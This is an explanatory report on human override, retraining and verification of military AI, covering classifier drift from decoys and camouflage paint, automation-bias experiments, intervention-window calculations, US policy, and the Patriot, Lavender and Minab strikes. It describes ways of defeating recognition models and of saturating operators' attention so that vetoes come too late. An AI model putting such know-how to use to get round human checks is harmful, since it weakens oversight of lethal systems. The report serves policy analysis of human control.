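# Overriding, retraining and verifying military AI systems under operational time pressure

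## What override, retraining and verification mean for a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in images, propose targets, respond to attacks on computer networks and steer unmanned vehicles. The US Defense Department, which the US government has also called the Department of War since September 2025, counted 378 separate uses by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress. A state that wants its officers to stay in charge of such systems must be able to override, retrain and verify them. Override is a human action that stops, reverses or replaces what an AI system is doing or recommending. Retraining uses new data to change a model's learned parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It includes fine-tuning, which adjusts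 an existing model instead of building a new one. Verification is the gathering of evidence that a given version of a system meets its requirements in the conditions of its intended use. Official documents distinguish verification, which checks whether a system matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether it serves its purpose, but "verification" here covers both.

In an invented example, a brigade's drones film the ground along a front, and a recognition model draws a box around anything it classifies as a missile launcher. For months, nine boxes in ten are right. Then the enemy sets out inflatable launchers with small heaters inside, and one morning the model marks twenty launchers, twelve of which are decoys. An analyst notices that no wheel tracks lead to one of them, rejects the box and holds the strike. That override saves a missile and perhaps the people living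 nearby, but it doesn't change the model, which will mark the same decoy on the next flight. So the brigade sends its footage to engineers, who label several hundred images of decoys and retrain the model on them. To verify the new version before anyone uses it, a test team runs it on footage the engineers never touched. It no longer marks the decoys, but it also misses a third of the real launchers under netting, so the team sends it back. For a few more days the brigade keeps the old model, and an analyst checks every box against a second sensor.

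The US Defense Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons with autonomous functions, lists decoys among the causes of failure, along with jamming, spoofing (false signals fed to a sensor), coding errors and human error. What happened to the brigade's model is called drift, a loss of accuracy because conditions no longer resemble the data the model learned from. A change of season or a new camera can cause drift, and in war the enemy also causes it on purpose. In June 2026 Russian military trucks appeared in bold zebra stripes, and Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the classifier's training images. A person sees through the disguise at once, but the classifier needs retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles.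 The Russians can then repaint, and a truck with a swirling pattern has already appeared. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, attributes the weakness to "brittleness", meaning that recognition models often depend on a few very specific features. Paint is cheaper than thousands of labelled images, so the side that repaints its vehicles has a standing advantage.

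### Why each ability needs the other two

An operator overrides a system only with a reason to doubt it, and a wrong box on a screen looks just like a right one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes doubt even less likely. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong output, as when a crew fires at a boxed decoy. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the machine raised no alert, as when a striped truck drives past without a box. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

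Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors of commission in future officers. They had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. An AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, and the cadets could change their answer. A comparison group of 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries had done the same task earlier. On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9%. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

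Another result from the same experiment bears more directly on verification. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser, human or machine, had gone through extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. So people with some training do adjust their trust to what they know about a system's tests, which is what one would want, provided that the tests deserve it. In the experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. A force that stamps "tested" on a model after trials in the wrong conditions would be teaching its best operators to override less at the wrong moment. (These were students looking at still pictures, and the design could not detect errors of omission, so the percentages themselves should not travel far.)

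Overriding an AI system can also be a mistake. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, though the figure also includes people who were simply confident in their first answer. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew relied on their own wrong judgment instead. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, is more critical of the system but also attributes the disaster to operators who misread ambiguous signals under stress, with too little preparation for degraded conditions. Operators need to know where a model is strong as well as where it is weak, and they can learn this only from testing.

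Retraining without verification can replace a known fault with an unknown one. Many of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so a change that stops it mistaking decoys for launchers can make it worse at recognizing real launchers under netting, and nobody will know until one fires. The Defense Department therefore requires new testing of any change made after a weapon's first operational trials, to show that critical safety features have not degraded. An autonomous weapon that needed senior officials' approval needs it again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. Verification alone documents a fault without fixing it, and its results become outdated because they are evidence only about conditions at the time of the test. Override without retraining wears analysts out, because they have to catch the same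 decoy on every flight. If someone keeps the boxes they reject, each is a labelled example for the next round of retraining.

American policy makes a similar division in different terms. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be controllable, steerable, reliable and robust. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to override. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and retraining is one of the main ways to do it. Verification gathers evidence about reliability (performing as required under given conditions) and robustness (maintaining performance under varied ones). The memorandum gave the department 90 days to update its weapons directive. That deadline passed in September 2026, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest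 public version.

### Authority on paper and practical ability

An officer has legal authority over a system when a law, order or contract allows them to stop it, demand a change to it or refuse to field it. Practical ability means being able to do any of these things before the harm is done. It requires people who know the system, data on the new conditions, computers for retraining and testing, access to the model, and time. The brigade commander in the invented case might have every legal power and still fail because no analyst is free or because the contract lets the supplier keep the model's parameters.

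On paper, the United States gives people a good deal of authority over its weapons. The weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though the government itself calls "appropriate" a flexible term, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Operators of weapons that the Defense Department classes as operator-supervised must also be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June 2026 would go further, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require by law a means of intervention or termination, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, monitoring data for the controllers and records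 of how a system selected its targets.

The Defense Department's independent weapons tester, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has limited resources for verification. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut civilian staff and any function that was redundant or not required by law, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of the programmes that reach the field by a fast track. By February 2026, its oversight list held 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The armed services also test their own weapons, so programmes that are not on the list may still be tested, but without this office's oversight. The Senate draft would make the same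 office responsible for evaluating military AI against adaptive adversaries, in a year when the Pentagon requested two-thirds less funding for it.

Sometimes a machine can do more than the rules permit. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission cycle alone. But an operator must make the final decision to attack, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview recounted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Human control that depends on a procedure can be real, but a new order can remove it overnight, with no technical barrier in the machine to prevent this.

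### Kinds of system, and who can change them

The kind of software determines what a unit can correct by itself. Here, "maker" means whoever holds the parameters, the training data and the training software. The maker is usually a company, but a force that has obtained all three is its own maker.

Image-recognition models sort what a camera or radar picks up into a fixed set of classes, such as truck, launcher or bus. They are the core of Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, which has detected objects in video and imagery since 2017. A unit in the field can raise the minimum confidence score at which the software draws a box around an object, limit the search to one area, hide a class that has become unreliable, or go back to an earlier version if it has kept one. These adjustments trade one error for another. For example, a higher minimum score removes some decoys but also some real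 launchers. Teaching the model to tell decoys from real launchers requires the maker to change its parameters.

Large language models generate text by predicting it piece by piece, and military staffs use them to summarise intelligence, compare plans and draft orders. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) points out that because these models are general-purpose, smaller states that could never afford to build one can license one for military use. A unit can rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request, replace the documents the model draws on, and decide which staff tasks it may handle. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier controls the parameters, the built-in refusals and usually the date of the next version. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, the user's own engineers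 can fine-tune it, but they cannot repeat or fully inspect the original training.

A software agent is a program, now mostly built around a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searching a database, directing a sensor, drafting a strike request or disconnecting a computer. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents fall in the Pentagon's categories, which are based on what a weapon does after activation. The most useful control in the field is limiting what the agent is permitted to do. An administrator can remove its access to a tool, cap the number of actions it may take in an hour, or require human approval before any important step. If other software enforces these limits, they hold regardless of what the model generates. Only the underlying model's maker can change how the agent reasons from a goal to a plan, because that reasoning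 is a property of the model.

Control software on vehicles turns sensor readings into steering, speed and altitude. Before launch, a crew can set the route, the boundaries and whether the vehicle should return, wait, land or continue if it loses contact. The maker is responsible for the control laws beneath those settings and the code that combines sensor readings into one estimate of position. The settings matter because some vehicles carry on after losing radio contact, when operators can no longer override them. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the targets, but the drones could correct their flight path after losing the radio signal. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on its target), could pursue a selected target after the data link failed. Russia's V2U reportedly selects and attacks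 targets without an operator.

Most fielded systems combine several of these kinds. A drone may carry a recognition model from one company and flight software from another, and both companies will have to help fix a fault in how the two interact. Relying on a maker does not always cause delay. The developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield awareness system, updated the live system while units were fighting, and Kreps reports that the updates arrived in days instead of months.

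### Three settings

Dynamic targeting means finding and striking targets that nobody planned in advance, usually within minutes or hours. AI has shortened the earlier steps of this process most. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system and twenty people to roughly match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand, and in the 2026 war against Iran commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that such targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Circumstances can also change after a strike is approved. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance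 aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is uncertain whether the original approval covers hunting them one by one. A commander can cancel a strike until the weapon leaves its launcher. After launch, some munitions accept an order to abort or divert before impact, but many do not.

In cyber response, software detects an intrusion and blocks an address, locks an account or disconnects a computer from the network, often within seconds, because an intruder's automated tools can spread through a network in minutes. Administrators can reverse much of this, for example by unlocking the account, but they cannot take back data the intruder has already copied out or restore files wiped without a backup. If the software wrongly disconnects an air-defence unit from its radar feed for four minutes, the unit has no data from that feed during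 that time, and reconnecting it later cannot change that. The American weapons directive does not cover cyber capabilities. A separate order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* (2026), sets cybersecurity requirements for national security systems that are at least as strict as those for other federal systems.

Unmanned navigation has the widest range of time scales. Avoiding a collision takes fractions of a second, too little time for a person to intervene. After losing the control link or the satellite signal, a crew may have anything from seconds, for a small drone among buildings, to hours, for a slow vessel on open sea. The intervention window, the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the moment the effect can no longer be prevented, depends on speed and surroundings as much as on software. A wrong turn can be reversed while there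 is empty space ahead, but a collision, a border crossing that another state has already seen, or the capture of a vehicle with its model still on board cannot. The directive has a gap here too, because it covers only armed platforms. It applies to an unmanned patrol boat with a gun but not to an unmanned supply boat, even one that runs down a fishing vessel.

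## Working out how much time there is to intervene

Whether an operator can override a system in time comes down to a sum. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and send a command, and then the command has to take effect:

time needed = notice + understand + decide + send + take effect

An override is possible only if this total fits within the intervention window, and the time left over is the margin. If the total is longer than the window, the override will come too late even if the stop button works.

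### An air-defence battery with 25 seconds

In another invented case, a battery of interceptor missiles guards an airfield. It launches at anything it classifies as a cruise missile unless the operator stops it, and nobody can recall an interceptor after launch. The radar picks up a track 16 km out, moving at 240 metres per second, and the battery will launch when the track is 10 km away. The track is a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, flying low along the usual approach to the runway. Its position on the screen is the first sign of the mistake. The intervention window is the 25 seconds the fighter takes to cover the 6 km.

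When an alarm sounds, the operator needs 2 seconds to turn to it, 8 to compare the track with the list of returning flights and 6 to decide. Sending the command takes 1 second, and the launcher takes 3 more to drop out of its firing sequence. The total is 20 seconds, with a margin of 5.

The crew will sometimes overrun that margin, because 20 seconds is only their average time. If their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, they will take longer than 25 seconds in about 11% of cases. To be in time 19 times out of 20, they would need a window of 26.6 seconds. A faster target also shortens the window. At 480 metres per second, it covers the same 6 km in 12.5 seconds, and above 300 metres per second the window is shorter than the crew's average time. At the original speed, a radar that detected the target 2 km further out would add about 8 seconds, which is probably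 more than drill could save.

Now suppose a real cruise missile appears at the same moment, at the same distance and speed. The operator hears both alarms but can study only one track at a time, and happens to start with the missile.

| Seconds after the alarms | Real missile | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Operator has noticed the track | 2 | 2 |
| Operator has understood it | 10 | 24 |
| Operator has decided | 16 | 30 |
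| A stop command would take effect | 20 | 34 |
| Window closes | 25 | 25 |

An operator needs 2 + 14*n* + 4 seconds to deal with *n* simultaneous alerts, so a 25-second window allows only one. With two, the command that should save the pilot comes 9 seconds late. To handle both in time, the operator would have to cut understanding and deciding from 14 seconds per track to 9.5. A second operator would solve the problem if the two could agree on who takes which track within the 5 seconds each has to spare. An enemy who knows the crew's limits can send a cheap drone alongside each missile to use up the crew's attention.

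All of this assumes that an alarm alerts someone to the problem. Without one, noticing it can take longer than all the other steps combined, and some projects may have nobody watching. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may improve. But the time to notice is the only part of the total that a force can't estimate at all until it has decided who will monitor the system.

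### Four arrangements of human control

If a force finds the margin too small, it can have humans decide earlier or let software do some of the stopping. There are four basic arrangements, and most real systems need a mixture.

When an operator must approve each action, the system proposes a target and waits. If the operator is too slow, the battery does not launch, which saves the pilot if the target is a friendly aircraft but lets the missile through if the threat is real. This is the safest default wherever a wrong attack is worse than a missed one, and it suits planned strikes and any dynamic targeting that leaves minutes to decide. It fails when there are too many targets to review or too little time to review one. An operator who needs 14 seconds to judge a track can clear about four a minute, so a raid of twenty drones in one minute would take five operators working without a pause.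 People under that pressure are likely to start approving what they haven't read. When the window is shorter than the 20 seconds the crew needs, requiring approval leaves the airfield undefended.

Under supervision with a veto, the system acts unless someone stops it. The defence keeps working while the operator is busy, and the operator can save attention for the tracks that look odd. But the operator's delay now harms whoever the system has wrongly targeted. In the airfield case, a veto is dependable if the crew has roughly 30 seconds or more and faces one alert at a time. With less than 20 seconds, it is worthless for most crews.

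US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems are exempt from this senior approval if they defend occupied bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target equipment rather than people. Ordinary weapons reviews still apply. The exemption makes military sense because a crew that had to approve each shot could lose the base, but a saturation attack is also when the supervisor has the least time to veto a shot.

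Limits set in advance work however fast an engagement moves. Before activating the weapon, a commander decides where it may attack, for how long and against what type of target, and nobody needs a radio link afterwards. These limits become less reliable the longer the weapon stays active, because the area can change after the commander last checked it. For example, if a munition may attack missile launchers inside a square 10 km wide for 20 minutes, a bus travelling at 40 km/h covers 13 km in that time and can enter and cross the square. Ten minutes would be safer, and on an empty sea several hours might be fine. The limit on target type also depends on how accurately the classifier identifies targets.

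With automatic stopping, software ends the action when a condition fails, for example when the link drops, the position estimate becomes too uncertain, or the target leaves the permitted area. Software can detect this in milliseconds, faster than any person can react. Hardware still limits how quickly the action ends, since the launcher at the airfield needs 3 seconds whether a person or software sends the command. The larger weakness is that designers have to foresee the condition and a sensor has to be able to measure it. A good decoy raises a classifier's confidence score, so a rule that stops the weapon at low confidence will not catch it. An enemy can also trigger the stop on purpose, for example by jamming the link, and it is not safe for a battery to stop firing in the middle of a raid.

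### Is a veto of a few seconds real control?

Many critics doubt that there is enough time to intervene. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes an officer with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner's model has recommended. The legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds. Analysts whom the officer has never met spent sixteen hours building the picture behind the recommendation, and nobody can audit that work in 90 seconds. The article also cites reports that Israeli personnel approved the recommendations of Lavender, a system used to list targets in Gaza, after about twenty seconds. The reporting relied on six unnamed officers, and the Israeli military rejects its figures, so the number is weak evidence about Gaza, but it is still useful for comparison. The airfield operator needs twenty seconds to compare one track with a list of flights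 and act on the result. Deciding whether a man is a combatant, and how many neighbours a bomb would kill, is far more work.

Defenders of faster systems reply that people can exercise judgment earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment over the use of force requires human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" someone will use a weapon, but not manual control of it. At the airfield, the evening before, a commander could bar the battery from launching at tracks on the runway approach. This would protect every returning pilot, including one whose alert coincides with another. But if the enemy learned of the rule, it could send a missile along that approach without the battery firing at it. Nobody can choose well between those dangers in 6 seconds, whereas the commander might take ten minutes to decide that evening,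 with the flight plan on the table and colleagues to ask.

The reply is therefore sound only if the earlier judgment was good and the facts behind it still hold. During the 2026 war against Iran, an American strike hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them girls. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that the technology scholar Kevin Baker blames old information in the Maven targeting system. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but was separate from it by 2016 at the latest. If Baker is right, the people who could have prevented the strike were those who maintained the database, because an officer with a veto would have seen nothing wrong on the screen. A few seconds are enough to catch a mistake that is visible on the display, such as a fighter on the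 runway approach, but to catch mistakes in the underlying data, a force needs someone with time to check it before the weapon is active.

### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 addresses both the human decision and the automatic stop. Its best-known clause requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A second clause requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" and under other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, add a general requirement that people be able to "disengage or deactivate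 deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

Officials often describe these rules as stricter than they are. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), but the phrase does not appear in the directive. Horowitz, who had the job of updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022, treats the supposed requirement as a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). A human is usually said to be "in the loop" when an operator selects the targets, "on the loop" when an operator can halt the weapon, and "out of the loop" when the weapon selects and engages targets alone. The directive permits all three, with more review for the last. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what the operator selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as the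 operator's choice, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon sent after a type of target is autonomous however small its search area. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of such weapons.

Allied policies use similar wording. According to The Cove, the British defence ministry's rules of November 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight", and its wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Australia's policy of March 2026 calls for lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls, but sets no operational standard for a commander facing a recommendation. In practice, Australian officers in a coalition work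 to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. Forty-two states, not including Australia, went further in a joint statement of September 2025 and advocated meaningful human control.

None of these phrases specifies a time in seconds. A general rule could hardly set one, because an airfield and a patrol boat need different figures, but without one a force can call any veto "appropriate". A ministry could address this by requiring each programme to state its intervention window and test whether ordinary crews can act within it while handling several alerts at once. If they can't, the programme would have to rely on limits set in advance and say so.

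The American bills of 2026 only partly address this. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would put the "appropriate levels" clause into law and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", the Arms Control Association reports. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a repository of failures and near misses, which could in time supply real figures for how long people take to intervene. But NOTUS points out that the bill does not define the judgment it requires. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that without accountability mechanisms the bill might preserve only "the appearance of human control". The House committee's version instructs the Pentagon to update its policy on many of the same issues but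 leaves more of the detail to the department.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is more specific than the directive about stopping. A weapon that could not stay within its limits would have to stop until both an operator and a commander had evaluated the problem, whereas the directive lets it continue after further input from an operator alone. The weapon could not widen its own area, time or targets without explicit human authorisation. A named commander would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. Operators would get near-real-time information about the quality of the data behind an output, which should help them understand an alert faster.

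Schiff's bill would also forbid weapons on unmanned platforms to select and engage new targets after communications fail or degrade. The 2023 directive has no such rule. A strong argument for the ban is that it covers the situation in which nobody can override the weapon. However, the Congressional Research Service expects militaries to use fully autonomous weapons where communications are unreliable, so the bill would remove much of the reason to build them for unmanned platforms. The Senate committee based its text mainly on a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

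### The unfinished revision of the directive

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. The update must make AI adoption deliberate, keep the systems subordinate to commanders, and fit the White House policy of faster adoption. The memorandum does not specify how much human judgment the updated directive should require. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. It also argues that the rules should treat the software and sensors that lead to a strike as a weapon system in their own right. The directive would then more clearly cover the earlier decisions, which people still have time to think about.

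An analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that the update to the directive may relax the human-judgment thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk autonomy. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, read the memorandum as placing accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about possible changes to the directive because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He also said it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

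The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security discussed it, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It could have changed the text without announcing it publicly, since the law requires only that the secretary notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days and give reasons. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists do not include a revised directive.

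## Overriding AI recommendations in dynamic targeting

Most of the AI in targeting recommends actions rather than firing weapons, so overriding it usually means that a person refuses a recommendation. US joint doctrine divides dynamic targeting into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), although the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* explains that the Army's brigades and divisions plan around a different cycle. A person can refuse at every step. Refusing takes a click at the find step but may require diverting a missile in flight at the engage step.

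### One launcher through six steps

In a hypothetical case, a truck-mounted rocket launcher is shelling a town from the surrounding farmland and drives off after every salvo. At ten in the morning, during the find step, a recognition model marks a long vehicle under some trees in drone video. In the Iran campaign, the Maven system did this kind of work by combining radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The analyst has to consider whether the shape could be something else, such as a grain trailer, and can dismiss the detection if so. Unless the software carries the dismissal over to later frames, it will mark the trailer again as a new detection. An analyst who catches this mistake nine times in ten has a 41% chance of missing it at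 least once in five appearances.

Fixing a target means establishing exactly where and what it is. The software may find a radio signal logged in the same field eight minutes earlier and offer it as confirmation. The analyst must check how old each report is and whether the reports are independent. If the signals team labelled the transmission "launcher" only because of last week's drone video, treating it as confirmation counts the same evidence twice. An analyst who isn't satisfied withholds the identification and requests observation by another sensor.

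While the truck moves, tracking software keeps the label attached to it. If the truck joins two similar ones and all three pass under a bridge, the software may attach the label to the wrong truck when they emerge. The screen may look normal, because the software is still following a truck. After any gap in view like this, the operator should drop the track and identify the vehicle again.

In the target step, someone chooses a weapon and decides whether to use it. Maven identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) summarises the doctrine, which requires three checks before approval: positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm weighed against military necessity, and a legal review. Suppose the truck has stopped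 60 metres from a farmhouse and the software proposes a large bomb. An analyst estimates that four people may be at home. The lawyer asks whether the expected harm would be excessive for the military gain, and whether a practicable precaution would reduce it. The commander can override the recommendation by refusing the strike, ordering a smaller warhead, or waiting until the truck has moved away from the house.

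The tool described in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) would make it easier for a commander to refuse an option, since another would soon be available. However, each new option needs the same three checks, so quick alternatives lengthen the reviewers' queue.

The commander approves a strike on a truck with a small guided munition that will take 60 seconds to arrive. Before launch, anyone with authority can abort the strike by telling the crew to hold. After launch, the crew has 50 seconds to divert the munition to an empty field, because it needs the last 10 seconds to make the turn. If a minibus pulls up beside the truck 35 seconds into the flight, 15 seconds remain to see it, call the abort and send the command. That is too short if the person watching the video has to ask the commander first, so the watcher needs authority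 to divert the weapon without asking.

After a strike, software compares before and after images and may recommend a second one. A person has to check whether the first strike worked and who is now near the wreck, including rescuers. Refusing the second strike can't undo the first, but if the wreck turns out to be a grain trailer, someone can correct the record before the same mistake goes back into the find step.

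Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that people remain indispensable to targeting because analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders decide. This describes their roles fairly, but how effective their checks are depends on how much time each person has.

### How long each recommendation gets

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and that AI could turn processes of hours or days into seconds. Whether both can hold depends on the number of reviewers:

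review time = reviewers on duty × time on duty ÷ number of recommendations

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the size of the Army's Maven team as 20 people. If 20 reviewers were always on duty, they would supply 28,800 minutes of attention a day.

| Tempo | What the figure describes | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 342 a day | Strikes: the average of 13,000 over 38 days | 84 minutes |
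| 1,000 a day | The first 24 hours, reported both as nominations and as targets hit | 28.8 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | Project Maven's own figure for one day of targeting, probably not strikes | 5.8 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | A goal for "high-quality" decisions | 72 seconds |

All four tempos are in Kane and Chaudhry or follow from their figures. They write that Central Command used Maven with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives the same number for targets hit. If both figures are exact, reviewers rejected almost nothing that day, but it is at least as likely that one round number is being used for two different quantities. The difference affects the workload because reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If they rejected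 half of all nominations, 1,000 strikes a day would mean 2,000 reviews of 14.4 minutes each.

Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, as saying that his command had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". The 5,000 figure more likely counts targets that the software processed than strikes, because 5,000 strikes in one day would be more than a third of the whole campaign.

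The number of reviewers is the least reliable figure in the calculation. The Army's twenty people ran a whole targeting process rather than just reviewing its results, and Central Command may have had many more people. Many of the first day's targets were probably fixed sites with files that analysts had prepared before the war, so the 28.8 minutes would be in addition to that earlier work. A "decision" in the hourly goal could also be something small, like confirming that a box contains a truck.

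Still, 72 seconds is very little time for a full review. Divided equally between identity, civilian harm and law, it leaves 24 seconds for each. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) made public the American manual on target development standards, which is 230 pages long. A force would need 480 reviewers on duty at all times to give each of 1,000 recommendations an hour the same 28.8 minutes as on the first day.

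### Patriot, Lavender and Minab

During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry write that the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, which conditioned operators to trust the system without question. They also relay a Defense Science Board task force's finding that once the system's assumptions stopped holding, the operators had no way to question the sensor data. Even operators who distrusted the screen would have needed something to check it against, such as a flight plan or a call to the air controllers. A stop command could have saved the three aircrew only if a battery's crew had such a source and enough time to use it. Limits set beforehand, like the protected runway approach at the invented airfield, don't depend on anyone noticing an error.

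Israel's Lavender system was used earlier in the targeting process, when people decide whom to look for. +972 Magazine, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, reported that the system flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers put its error rate at 10%. If those figures were right, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though being listed did not necessarily mean being attacked. Twenty reviewers could review the whole list in little more than ten hours at the reported 20 seconds a name, but would need 37 days at 28.8 minutes a name.

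Israel's military has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that it is a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether that independent examination took place. If it did, the 20 seconds may have been only one stage of the review. Otherwise, being able to reject names did little to prevent errors, because a reviewer can't find one wrong name in ten without seeing the evidence behind each.

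The third case is the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Early reports counted at least 175 dead. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission later counted 157, including 123 children. The mission found that two cruise missiles hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had published no findings by late October, and officials reportedly planned to wait until after the November elections. The account below therefore relies heavily on unnamed sources.

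According to Air Force Times, the school had been walled off from the Revolutionary Guard's compound years earlier, stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation, had its own website and was active on social media. An American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected, according to the Los Angeles Times, as cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the site as a target and passed that label to Central Command, according to the New York Times, as cited in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.

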